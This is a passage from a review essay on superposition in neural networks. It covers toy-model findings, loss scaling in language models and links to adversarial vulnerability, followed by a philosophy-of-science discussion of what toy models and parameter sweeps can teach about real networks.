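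This ambiguity matters for real language models, where other researchers have found days, months and years arranged in circles. Whether each circle is a single two-dimensional feature is contested, according to Shi and colleagues, because many correlated one-dimensional features could form the same circle when compressed into a small space.

### Loss and width in language models

To test whether superposition occurs in a trained language model, researchers must decide what counts as a feature. Liu and colleagues, whose toy networks had a loss that fell as 1/m, chose tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input and produces as output. They examined the language model head, the last table of weights, which turns the hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. Each token has its own direction in this table, so they could read the directions straight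 from the weights.

The study covered four families of openly available models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Across these models, the average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. The frequency of tokens followed a power law with an exponent near 1, which is within the range where the toy networks obeyed the 1/m law. Liu and colleagues then fitted the models' losses with

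L = C/mᵃ + L₀

The second term, L₀, is the loss that more width can't remove, for example because nobody can predict every next word. In the toy law, a is 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. With the fitted value, doubling the width would cut the first term by 47 percent instead of 50. The researchers also derived a from published results for the Chinchilla models, whose loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35. Since the number of parameters grows as about m^2.52, a is 0.35 × 2.52, or about 0.88.

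These are close matches for a network that has no layers between its input and hidden vector and learns to copy its input instead of predicting the next word. But the overlaps show little more than that the token directions are well spread, because 1/m is the average for many evenly spread directions, as in the toy networks.

An exponent near 1 can also arise without superposition. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a wide network do the same job with independent errors, and averaging the errors also gives a loss proportional to 1/m. They argue that this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Wider language models are also usually deeper. To attribute the exponent to width, Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, and they acknowledge that they don't know how that loss behaves.

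Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit supports one interpretation of the language model head but does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. Such a test would be closer to a sweep than to a comparison of finished models.

Realistic data could also change the advice about weight decay. Liu and colleagues used independent features and found that weight decay made their toy networks drop some of them. They suggest that training with less of it could produce better language models. In the Wikipedia networks, weight decay encouraged related words to share directions, so its effect on a language model may depend on how strongly the features are correlated.

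### Small changes that add up

The link to adversarial examples was the part of the forecast to which Elhage and colleagues attached a "perhaps". An attacker can exploit interference by slightly changing every feature that overlaps with a target, all at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. Changing each by 0.01 in the helpful direction moves the target's readout, before the bias and ReLU, by

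100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1

The whole change to the input also has a length of only 0.1, so it works as well as changing the target feature directly. Ordinary sparse inputs almost never combine a hundred small changes in this way, so training does little to make the network resistant to them.

Elhage and colleagues tested adversarial changes to the input of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there were good explanations that did not involve it.

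*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions at 30 densities. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped sharply where the features formed opposed pairs. They could not explain the dip, but suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps between features matters as well as the amount.

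Varying the density also changes the test data, which is the usual weakness of comparisons across sparsities. Gorton and Lewis avoided this in their second experiment, where they trained networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs, a standard defence called adversarial training. At the same density, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and represented fewer features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition this way in a brief experiment, but to eliminate it they had to allow attacks as large as 80 percent of the input's length.

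For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They could not change the amount of superposition in these networks or measure it directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and treated high reconstruction error as a sign of superposition. More robust classifiers had lower error. Attacked images also activated more of the learned directions than normal images did, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of the network.

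Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of another reason why the error should fall. But a robust network might discard fine detail, so that its activations vary along fewer directions. That would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not any features overlapped.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the need for a proxy by studying the last layer of classifiers, where each class has a known direction. They began with an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input. The network has to squeeze this evidence through a narrow layer. For an attack that turns class s into class t, they proved that the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

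Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Here Wₑ is the table that maps inputs to the narrow layer, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. The attack uses every input whose direction overlaps with the difference between wₛ and wₜ, including inputs that are evidence for unrelated classes.

A standard search method found attacks very similar to those given by this formula. The cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

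Correlations also explained when attacks designed for one network worked on another. With independent inputs, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When each class was correlated with one partner, 33 percent did. When correlations connected all the classes in a cycle, separately trained networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

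Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to that of language models. When an attack made one of these networks mistake a truck for a car, it also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects. For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the uninvolved classes was 0.89 when the inserted layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Even without an inserted layer, strong weight decay concentrated the activations in about 6 dimensions instead of 29 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

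This is the best evidence that attacks on a trained network can exploit overlapping directions, but it doesn't show that overlap is the main reason the network is vulnerable. Shi and colleagues note that the vision transformers' resistance to attack was low and roughly constant as the layer narrowed. So narrowing the layer changed what the attacks looked like more than how well they worked. The artificial networks became safe once every class had its own dimension, but the image classifiers did not. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

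### Features that nobody can list

Most of these tests used features that researchers could name in advance, such as words, tokens or image classes. But the hypothesis that motivated the toy networks is about the concepts in a network's middle layers, and nobody has a list of those concepts.

Recent papers disagree about whether superposition is common. Stevinson and colleagues call it the norm, and point out that the language model Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, which forces many token directions to overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, says that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Both statements can be true if the first is about tokens and the second is about concepts.

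According to Shi and colleagues, settling the second question would require recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions, using a single readout method. The closest result they describe comes from a 2023 study of individual neurons in language models. In the early layers, neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three such neurons' activations identified the compound almost perfectly. The researchers took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. The three neurons may instead have detected finer features that happened to coincide in that word.

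Sparse autoencoders alone can't establish how many features a network has. Researchers choose in advance how many directions an autoencoder may learn, so finding a million directions doesn't show that the network has a million features. An autoencoder can also recover meaningful directions where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

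Measurements that rely on autoencoders can therefore conflict. Gorton and Lewis concluded from theirs that robust networks use less superposition. In another 2025 study, Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's directions, and found that adversarial training could increase this estimate. Whether the estimate rose or fell depended on how hard the task was for a network of that size. Nobody can tell which measure is more accurate without knowing the true features. Shi and colleagues accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but think it is still unresolved how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

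There is hardly any evidence for or against some predictions. Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to use less superposition, because running only a few neurons on each input lets these models have more neurons in total. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this, although the toy experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues are relevant.

The table sorts the main toy findings by how well evidence from real text or trained networks supports them. "Supported" means that this evidence agrees with the finding, within the limits given.

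| Toy finding | Status | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Directions overlap when features outnumber dimensions | Supported | Certain for tokens in the output layer; open for concepts in middle layers |
| Loss falls as 1/m | Supported | Liu and colleagues' fitted exponent is 0.91; other causes could produce a similar value |
| Overlap makes attacks possible | Supported | Stevinson and colleagues predicted side effects of attacks on image classifiers; other causes also matter |
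| Correlated features lie close together when space is short | Supported | Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words in Wikipedia text and in a small transformer |
| Features form opposed pairs and regular polygons | Altered | Related words form circles and clusters; polygons could survive among unrelated words |
| Interference is noise that the network has to filter out | Altered | Related words improve each other's reconstruction, though most recovered words still need filtering |
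| Sharp borders separate ignored, shared and dedicated features | Untested | Nobody can vary the density of a language model's features while keeping the rest fixed |
| Smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps in geometry | Untested | The evidence comes from toy networks |
| Networks trained on little data store whole examples in superposition | Untested | The measure used on handwritten digits did not separate memorized digits from unusual ones |
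| Mixture-of-experts models use less superposition | Untested | Only toy experiments bear on it |

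## Whether a model of no actual system can teach anything about the world

Where researchers have compared the toy findings with real text and trained networks, those comparisons now provide most of the evidence. For the untested findings, the toy networks are the only evidence. Philosophers of science have long argued about cases like this. They use the word "target" for the actual system that a model represents, and many have held that people learn from a model because it represents its target. If they are right, a model without a target can't teach anyone about the world.

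The toy superposition network seems to model no actual system, because nobody built it to represent InceptionV1 or a particular language model. But whether it has a target depends on how one reads the paper that introduced it.

### What the toy network could be a model of

Elhage and colleagues use invented input to represent the activations of an imagined network with a neuron for every feature. They also call toy models "useful proxies" for real networks, although they doubt how much would carry over. These remarks can be read in three ways.

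On the *hypothetical* reading, the model's target is the imagined large network together with a smaller one that imitates it. Neither network exists, but a model can have a target that doesn't exist, as an architect's model of an unbuilt house does.

On the *generic* reading, the model's target is neural networks in general, or at least all trained networks with more features than dimensions. Ecologists often treat predator-prey models this way, without a particular ecosystem in mind.

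On the *no-target* reading, the network does not represent any other system. Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a network trained in the ordinary way would use superposition, and one example is enough to show this, whether or not it resembles any other network.

Each reading sets a different standard. On the hypothetical reading, the invented data must match what the imagined network would produce. On the generic reading, the results must hold across trained networks, which is far more demanding. On the no-target reading, the results only have to be correct for the toy network.

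### Learning by resemblance

In its purest form, the representational view says that a model and its target share a structure. *Modelling and representing* (Knuuttila, 2011) describes the usual way of making this precise as isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between the parts of two systems that preserves the relations between them. Suppose someone could match each toy feature with a concept in a language model, so that any two toy directions overlapped exactly as much as their counterparts. Every fact about the toy network's angles would then hold in the language model too, which would explain why studying one teaches people about the other.

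Tarja Knuuttila, a philosopher of science, lists several problems with treating representation as isomorphism. Isomorphism works in both directions, so the language model would represent the toy network just as much as the toy network represents the language model. Every system is also isomorphic to itself without being a model of itself. And a model that got some of the angles wrong would not count as a representation at all, although scientists use inaccurate models all the time.

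On the hypothetical reading, the toy data can't fail to match their target, because the imagined network has exactly the features that the experimenters gave it. *Non-Representational Models and Objectual Understanding* (Pincock and Poznic, 2024) raises the same difficulty about engineers' plans. If a plan represents a possible object, it is trivially accurate as long as the object is possible. This kind of accuracy can't explain how anyone learns about actual networks.

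On the generic reading, the match fails for many findings. Networks with a tanh readout hardly use superposition, the quadratic network puts its shared features in one large block, and related words from Wikipedia form circles, so no single arrangement is common to all neural networks. A defender of resemblance could compare only a more widely shared property, such as overlapping directions. But to check whether the middle layers of a language model have that property, researchers would need a list of the model's features, which nobody has.

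On the no-target reading, the representational view implies that the toy network teaches nothing about the world beyond itself.

Other philosophers hold that a model represents whatever scientists use it to represent. This view allows for inaccurate models and explains why the toy network represents the language model and not the other way round. Knuuttila objects that it no longer explains much. If the toy network represents language models only because researchers treat it as a stand-in, we still don't know why treating it that way should teach them anything.

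### Models as built objects

The alternative began with *A Parser as an Epistemic Artifact*, a 2003 paper by Knuuttila and Atro Voutilainen about a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. They proposed thinking of models as epistemic artifacts, things that people make for a purpose and learn from. Such an artifact has a material form, and people can study it in its own right. Someone who writes a parser and finds that it misreads a sentence learns that the rules were incomplete, whether or not human readers apply rules like these.

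In 2011 Knuuttila turned this into a general account of models, starting from how people build them. Modellers deliberately leave most things out to make a question manageable. If the aim is resemblance, every omission is a flaw to fix, but on the artifactual view, the omission may be what makes the model useful. A network with 10,000 features is more realistic than one with two, but it is harder to find out why a particular feature disappears from it.

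People learn from a model by changing it and watching what happens. To do this, they need the model in a concrete form, such as equations on paper, a computer program or a living cell. Each form makes some inferences easy and others hard, and it can add effects that modellers can't always separate from what they want to study.

In *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, Knuuttila (2020) describes models as "purpose-built systems of dependencies" that are constrained enough to answer a pending scientific question.

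But the numbers in a toy network do seem to represent something. Knuuttila (2021), in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, distinguishes internal from external representation. A road sign for a dangerous turn represents internally because it has a meaning within the system of traffic signs, and people who know the system understand it even in a warehouse. It represents externally only when workers put it up beside an actual bend. In the same way, an input of 0.8 in the third position means that feature 3 is active at 0.8, whatever network it might come from. Readers can use the imagined large network to understand the numbers without treating it as the model's target.

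Confidence in a model's results then has to come partly from the established knowledge and methods used to build it and partly from comparison with other models, experiments and observations, rather than from resemblance to a real system. Scientists have to establish separately whether the model matches a real system, and Knuuttila expects that process to be indirect and usually inconclusive.

Knuuttila and Mieke Boon applied this account in 2011 to Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, a frictionless engine that nobody could build. Pincock and Poznic quote Knuuttila and Boon's conclusion that each stage of Carnot's model developed the theoretical ideas that made the next stage possible, and that the purpose was not to picture real engines in more detail. Most of the toy networks have a similar history. Henighan and colleagues limited the data and Guo and colleagues widened the hidden layer, but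 neither group was trying to copy a particular language model. The Wikipedia experiment is the main exception, because it replaced invented data with real text.

### Tobin's imaginary economy

One of Knuuttila's examples comes from economics. In the 1950s and 1960s, Milton Friedman and other monetarists argued that changes in the money supply cause changes in national income. Their most important evidence was that the money supply and its growth rate reached their turning points before income did. In 1970 James Tobin asked whether the same timing could arise in an economy where money caused nothing.

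Tobin wrote down two simple mathematical models of an economy. In the first, which followed Friedman, the monetary authorities set the money supply and income responds. In the second, which Tobin called ultra-Keynesian, investment and government spending determine income, and the money supply adapts to the needs of trade. This second model also assumes that the price level is fixed and that investment does not depend on interest rates. Tobin did not believe that any real economy worked this way, yet the model was consistent with all the timing evidence that Friedman had reported.

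A simpler case than Tobin's partly explains how an effect can come before its cause. Suppose income rises and falls in a smooth four-year cycle, and the money supply copies it exactly and without delay. Money grows fastest halfway through its rise, one year before income peaks. An economist who compares the growth rate of money with the level of income will find that money leads by a year, even though income drives the money supply. In Tobin's model, the amount of money also turned before income did, which this arithmetic alone does not explain.

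Tobin denied that his model resembled an actual economy, so resemblance can't explain why economists valued the result. The model was useful because it showed that the timing "can be generated by a structure in which money has no causal role". For this, its output had to match Friedman's observations, but its internal workings didn't have to match those of an actual economy, as they would if it were meant to represent one.

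Tobin's result is also a reason for caution about the toy networks. These networks reproduce the polysemantic neurons that researchers had seen in real networks, but rotation and random initialization can produce such neurons without any superposition. As with Friedman's timing evidence, a match between the model's output and the observation doesn't identify the cause.

### The two-feature sweep as an artifact

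The sweep with two features and one dimension fits Knuuttila's description closely. Elhage and colleagues used it to study when a network keeps the less important of two features, and they removed nearly everything that could complicate the answer. In one dimension, two directions can only agree or oppose each other, so there are no other angles to consider. Density determines how often the features collide, importance determines how much a collision adds to the loss, and together they determine which weights are best.

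The experimenters learned things they had not put into the model, even though they had put in a great deal, including the independence of the features, the uniform values and the squared error. The position of the boundary, and the difference between p and p² that explains it, follow from these assumptions, but nobody knew them until someone trained the networks or worked out the integral. The confused solution, where both features share a direction, is an even better example because the experimenters had not expected it.

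Tom McGrath found that solution by leaving out the biases and letting the weights take any value. This is puzzling on the representational view, because removing the biases made the network no more like any real one and less like the networks that Elhage and colleagues had trained. On the artifactual view, it is an ordinary way of learning from a model, since the simplification made it possible to calculate the whole loss surface.

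The sweep also shows why the form of a model matters. Researchers studied the same two features in three forms:

| Form | What it made possible | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Three losses calculated by hand | Seeing why density has the effect it does | Any solution missing from the list |
| Trained networks | Finding solutions that nobody had listed | Why the borders lie where they do |
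| Exact loss surface | Finding every minimum | What biases would change |

The account is less useful for judging how far the results generalize. It explains how researchers can learn about networks of this design, but they need other evidence to draw conclusions about other systems.

### Learning with a model instead of from it

Some philosophers want to move further away from representation. In *Learning Without Representation*, Târziu and Trpin class Knuuttila with the weaker representationalists, who tie representation to the aims of a model's users. According to Târziu and Trpin, the whole group claims that scientists learn about the world by studying models, and that a representational relationship makes this possible. The second claim is hard to find in Knuuttila's work, and her 2021 paper denies that knowledge always requires even a partly accurate copy of the world.

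Târziu and Trpin accept both claims for physical models. Biologists study the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 959 body cells, to learn how nerves grow in other animals. Their findings apply to those animals only if the same molecular mechanisms exist across species and the worm's genes have counterparts with similar functions elsewhere. Târziu and Trpin call such hypotheses epistemic tethers.

They reject both claims for abstract models, by which they mean all non-physical models. Their example is George Hadley's 1735 account of the trade winds. Hadley proposed that warm air rises at the equator, flows towards the poles, sinks and returns along the ground, while the Earth's rotation deflects it. The account was wrong about the middle latitudes, where it predicted northwest winds but observers later found southwest winds. In the 1850s, William Ferrel and James Thomson added forces that Hadley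 had overlooked, which produced a second loop of air turning in the opposite direction. On this view, Hadley's model could contain no more than he had put into it, so meteorologists learned about the atmosphere *with* the model rather than *from* it, by reorganizing what they knew whenever an observation didn't fit.

By this definition a toy network is abstract and can yield nothing new, as the sceptic said. But the classification is awkward, because Târziu and Trpin say that abstract models have no existence apart from a target, need no tether and follow only the laws of thought. A toy network runs without a target, and gradient descent, which nobody could carry out in thought, determines its weights. Applying its results to a language model also requires hypotheses much like those about the worm, for example that the language model's features are rare and that its later layers can suppress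 interference. In these respects the toy network is closer to the worm than to Hadley's winds.

People can learn from a toy network even though its settings, starting weights and training data determine its behaviour, because they may not know beforehand what that behaviour will be. Mathematicians learn from long calculations for the same reason.

The comparison with Hadley is more useful for showing how knowledge improved. Meteorologists had to change Hadley's model to fit observations of actual winds. McGrath's correction came from another calculation, so it improved what researchers knew about toy networks but gave no evidence about whether real ones behave similarly. The Wikipedia experiment was closer to the meteorologists' practice, because real word frequencies changed the account of interference.

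Târziu and Trpin also argue that a model can be useful without being accurate. They imagine three maps of an unseen country, all of which imply that crossing it takes a month. On one map the reason is the country's size, on another a mountain range, and on the third a river. If only the travel time matters, the maps are equally good. But interpretability researchers often want to change a network as well as predict it. Those who hope to remove superposition need to know what causes it, just as someone planning a bridge needs to know whether there is a river.

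### Representation without resemblance

In *Representation and Artefactualism*, Sartori (2026) argues that models can represent targets without resembling them. Sartori builds on an account by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, in which scientists first interpret an object, for example by reading numbers as features. The object then represents a target if it refers to the target, it makes certain properties stand out, a key translates those properties into others, and scientists attribute the translated properties to the target.

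With a key, a model can represent its target without resembling it. Litmus paper turns red in acid, and chemists use a key to translate the colour into a level of acidity, though the colour does not resemble acidity. A map's scale translates centimetres into kilometres. A model that attributes the wrong properties to its target still represents it.

For the toy network, most of this is easy to supply on the generic reading. The network refers to trained networks in general, and a sweep makes the effect of density stand out. The key is harder to supply, because nobody knows which statement about a language model the toy network's numbers should translate into. In the hand calculation, for example, an extra feature half as important as the other joins an opposed pair below a density of about 0.67, and this threshold has no known counterpart in a language model. A looser key might give "trained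 networks are susceptible to storing rare features in overlapping directions", which is much more plausible but much less informative.

Sartori's account shows where the problem lies but isn't meant to solve it. Sartori accepts that scientists can justify a claim about a target only by looking outside the model, at other models, theories and data. Knuuttila says nearly the same. In practice, both would ask for the same evidence before applying a phase diagram to a language model.

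They disagree about how much each account explains. Sartori calls it "terribly general" to say that models are artifacts for answering questions, since this doesn't distinguish the many things scientists do with models. The complaint has some force. It helps to ask separately whether the researchers interpreted a toy network correctly, whether they have a key, and whether the translated claim is true. But these questions are mainly about applying a result to a target, and they help less in explaining how McGrath learned something by leaving out the biases.

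Sartori also allows for models that represent nothing, including preliminary models, which scientists use mainly to develop later ones. The original toy network has had this role, since later researchers kept its architecture and changed the data or the width. It could also serve as a plan. Pincock and Poznic compare a shopper's list with the list of a detective who records what the shopper picks up. If the list and the basket differ, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Developers who used a phase diagram to design a network without superposition would be like the shopper, because they would change the network if superposition appeared anyway. They would still need to know that the diagram applied to their network.

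Sartori and Knuuttila come closest to disagreeing directly over Tobin's model. Knuuttila says the model has no actual target and establishes an economic possibility. Sartori argues that this must be a possibility for real economies, so with a suitable key the model does represent them, by supporting the claim that a real economy *could* work this way. Their dispute is then about what "could" means.

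### Knowing what is possible

Modal knowledge is knowledge of what is possible, impossible or necessary, rather than of what is actually the case. Knuuttila distinguishes two kinds of possibility. Something is epistemically possible if current scientific knowledge does not rule it out. For all anyone knows, a certain layer of a language model may hold twice as many features as it has dimensions, or it may not. Something is objectively possible if the world allows it, even if it has never happened.

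A model on paper can leave open whether the system it describes is objectively possible. Tobin never said whether an economy even roughly like the ultra-Keynesian one could exist. Synthetic biologists went further with the repressilator, a loop of three genes, each suppressing the next. Equations and simulations predicted that the levels of the three proteins would rise and fall in turn. The three genes do not occur in this arrangement in nature, and many of the relevant quantities were unknown. In 2000, Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler put the circuit into bacteria, which began to flash. The flashes were irregular and differed from cell to cell, so Knuuttila calls the result only a partial success. But it showed that a circuit of this kind could work in a living cell, which the equations had not established.

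Other researchers built an electronic copy to study the irregularity. They got a population of these circuits to flash in step, which the bacteria did not do. But they lacked what Sartori calls a key, a way to relate the electrical quantities to the biochemical ones, so they couldn't explain the difference.

The two-feature sweep similarly moved from paper to a working system. The hand calculation did not settle whether training would find the opposed pair. The trained networks, which are themselves neural networks, showed that it does.

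But a sweep gives more than a single possibility. Knuuttila draws on the philosopher Soazig Le Bihan, who describes modal understanding as knowing how to navigate a space of possibilities. This includes knowing how one set of dependencies produces a phenomenon, how different sets are related, and which constraints hold everywhere in the space. The toy networks illustrate all three. The contrast between p and p² explains how sparse inputs lead to sharing. Replacing ReLU with squaring keeps the three regions but changes the geometry. The feature dimensionalities can't add up to more than m, whatever the weights, which Fred Zhang's argument proves without training a network.

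### Testing the belief that m dimensions hold at most m features

In 2009 the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff described what people can learn from models that resemble nothing real, which he called minimal models. On his account, people learn from a model when building or analysing it gives them good reason to change their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. A minimal model can do this for hypotheses about what is impossible or necessary. If the model is credible, it presents a relevant possibility, and a single such possibility counts against the claim that none exists.

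The standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard. Two kinds of pieces stand on the squares, and a piece moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if the rule lets every piece stay in some positions where its kind is in the minority, the board usually separates into large blocks. This gives us a reason to doubt that segregated neighbourhoods can arise only from strong prejudice.

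In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, Roberto Fumagalli objects that defenders of this view never explain which properties of a minimal model are supposed to produce the learning. He concludes that such a model can't teach anyone about a real target without additional information or assumptions about that target. For example, to draw a conclusion about cities from the checkerboard model, one has to assume that residents could choose their homes in roughly the way the model describes.

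Grüne-Yanoff requires a model to be credible, which makes his position closer to Fumagalli's than it looks. People presumably judge whether the checkerboard is credible from what they know about residents and cities, and Fumagalli says that this sort of information is needed. The remaining question is how much of it a given conclusion requires.

That amount varies a great deal for the belief that m dimensions hold at most m features, because the sentence can mean several things:

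| Version of the belief | Do the toy networks refute it? |
|---|---|
| m weighted sums can't preserve every combination of more than m features | No, because it is true |
| No ReLU readout can recover more than m features, even if only one is active at a time | Yes, by calculation |
| Ordinary training never produces a network that does this | Yes, by example |
| A particular layer of a particular language model holds at most m features | No, not without facts about that layer |

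The true version is a fact of linear algebra, and superposition does not avoid it. Superposition works because the lost combinations are rare.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions is enough to refute the readout version of the belief. This modest result is mathematical, so it needs no information about the world. With a more flexible readout, the belief fails even more easily. For example, two on/off features fit into the single number x₁ + 2x₂, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a lookup table can recover both.

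Fumagalli's objection doesn't apply to the version of the belief about training, which is the one that mattered in 2022. That belief covers all networks trained in the ordinary way, and the toy network is one of them, so it can refute the belief without resembling any other network. Schelling's checkerboard is not a city, so connecting it with cities requires a further assumption.

Fumagalli is right about the particular layer. To conclude that it holds more than m features, we would have to know that there are that many features to represent, that they are active rarely enough, that later layers can tell them apart, and that training found a way to represent them all. We can't learn any of this from the toy networks.

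Grüne-Yanoff's account is still useful here because it covers changes in confidence as well as proof. Suppose a researcher believes a layer with 512 neurons holds at most 512 features, only because they think no network could store more. The toy networks remove that reason, so the researcher should be less sure about the layer, even though nobody has measured it. This inference does require some information about the target, namely that it is a trained network with nonlinear units. But the researcher already had that information, and it is far less than a list of the layer's features.

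Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, later distinguished five kinds of learning from models of merely possible processes, conditions or results, with examples from economics, biology, psychology and sociology. Such models can test beliefs about what is necessary in the same way as beliefs about what is impossible. For instance, the quadratic network with Laplace-distributed features is a counterexample to the belief that features must be exactly zero most of the time to share dimensions in a network.

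Counterexamples can't show that something must happen, or that it can't, however many networks researchers train. Even if every network in a sweep used superposition below a certain density, networks with another activation function might behave differently, as those with tanh did. Ruling out exceptions takes a proof that covers every case. Such a proof exists for the linear network, where superposition never helps when features are independent, but no comparable result exists for language models.

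## Varying parameters as a form of experiment

A parameter sweep seems like an experiment, because researchers train hundreds of small networks, changing one condition while holding the others fixed, and record what each network learned. It can also be described as a long calculation. The networks exist only in a computer, and the training program follows rules that the researchers wrote, so the choice of data, loss and random starting weights determines the result. Which description fits better affects how far the results generalize beyond the toy network.

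### A member of the class

A toy network is itself a trained neural network, whereas a simulated storm is not a storm. Elhage and colleagues rely on this when they conclude that "neural networks exhibit these properties in at least some regimes". The toy networks have the properties and are neural networks, so some neural networks have them. This argument requires a trained network. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's theorem about the cubic readout, for example, concerns possible weights and doesn't show that any trained network has them.

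A result in a toy network can show that some networks behave a certain way, but researchers need a reason to think the toy network is typical before they extend the result to large networks. Similarly, bats are proof that some mammals fly, but nobody could learn from a bat whether horses do.

Currie and Levy, in *Why Experiments Matter*, build their account of experiments on this requirement. They describe an experiment that tests a hypothesis as the controlled study of a specimen. Control means that researchers isolate an object, change only the properties of interest, and can repeat the procedure. A specimen is a typical instance of whatever the hypothesis is about. Their main example is Isaac Newton's work with prisms in the 1660s. Newton let a beam of sunlight through a hole in a shutter, spread it into a spectrum with one prism, and sent one narrow part at a time through a second. Different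 parts bent by different amounts, and Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays. The conclusion covers sunlight in general because the light at that window was typical, and passing through the hole did not change its composition.

Sweeps give researchers excellent control. They can change only the density of the features, then repeat the run a thousand times. But the toy network is not a specimen of trained networks in general. According to Currie and Levy, whether an object is a specimen depends partly on whether researchers obtained it by a procedure that doesn't favour unusual cases. Newton used whatever light arrived, whereas Elhage and colleagues designed their network and invented its data to match their guesses about real features.

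This shortcoming doesn't affect the claim that some networks use superposition, since one case proves it, even an atypical one. Currie and Levy explicitly exclude such possibility proofs from their account, along with experiments that look for new phenomena.

One object can also play both roles. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, discusses Richard Lenski's study of *E. coli*, which began in 1988 with twelve identical populations. After 10,000 generations, three of them had mutation rates about a hundred times higher. Biologists inferred that the same mechanism might operate in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, the same or closely related organisms. They also noticed that the cells in one population grew larger in sudden steps, and suggested that a similar process might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. In this second inference, the bacteria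 stand in for unknown species from the distant past, much as a model would.

A toy network is likewise a good specimen for testing a hypothesis about small ReLU networks that compress sparse, independent features, but it is a model when the hypothesis is about the middle layers of a language model. Parke concludes that calling a study an experiment or a simulation does not by itself settle how reliable its inferences are.

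According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, the philosopher Isabelle Peschard distinguishes what an experiment is about from what motivates it. Biologists who experiment on worms learn first about worms, even if they hope to understand animals in general. Researchers who simulate a storm, by contrast, are not trying to learn about the computer. By this test too, a sweep is an experiment, because researchers learn first about the network they trained, even though their motivation is to understand language models.

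### Results that surprise and results that confound

The complaint that a sweep only returns what its makers put in has a close parallel in economics. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares laboratory experiments on people with mathematical models of an economy. Both can surprise economists, but economists choose everything that goes into a model, so in principle they can trace even the strangest result back to its assumptions. An experiment can also *confound* them, meaning that it produces a pattern existing theory can't explain, because the people in the laboratory bring in something that the economist did not.

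Morgan illustrates this with Edward Chamberlin's classroom markets of 1948. Chamberlin gave students cards with the prices at which they were willing to buy or sell, and let them bargain. The average price was lower than standard theory predicted and the number of sales was higher, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. If the rules had forced everyone to trade at the predicted price, the experiment could not have produced this doubt. Morgan calls such excessive control "over-taming", and advises anyone designing an experiment to ask where the participants can act independently.

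Mary Morgan argues that models can surprise researchers, but only experiments on the world can confound them with results that existing knowledge can't explain. By her standard, a toy network can only surprise, because researchers write the data generator, the architecture and the loss, and training follows from these. For example, nobody planned the plateaus that Nelson Elhage found in the 400-feature sweep, yet the ReLU and the number of dimensions explain the wide one at 1/2, where features share dimensions in pairs.

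Other results are hardly surprising given the loss. In the dispute over compressed computation, for example, replacing the squared error with the fourth power of the error made a network compute all the functions instead of half of them. Such a result mostly shows the effect of the choice of loss. Morgan mentions a related danger, which Marcel Boumans calls built-in justification, in which modellers include enough of the behaviour they want to explain that the model is bound to reproduce it.

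This charge does not apply to the toy networks in at least one important case. Superposition appeared only when the inputs were sparse and the network had a ReLU, and nobody had worked out beforehand what that combination would do.

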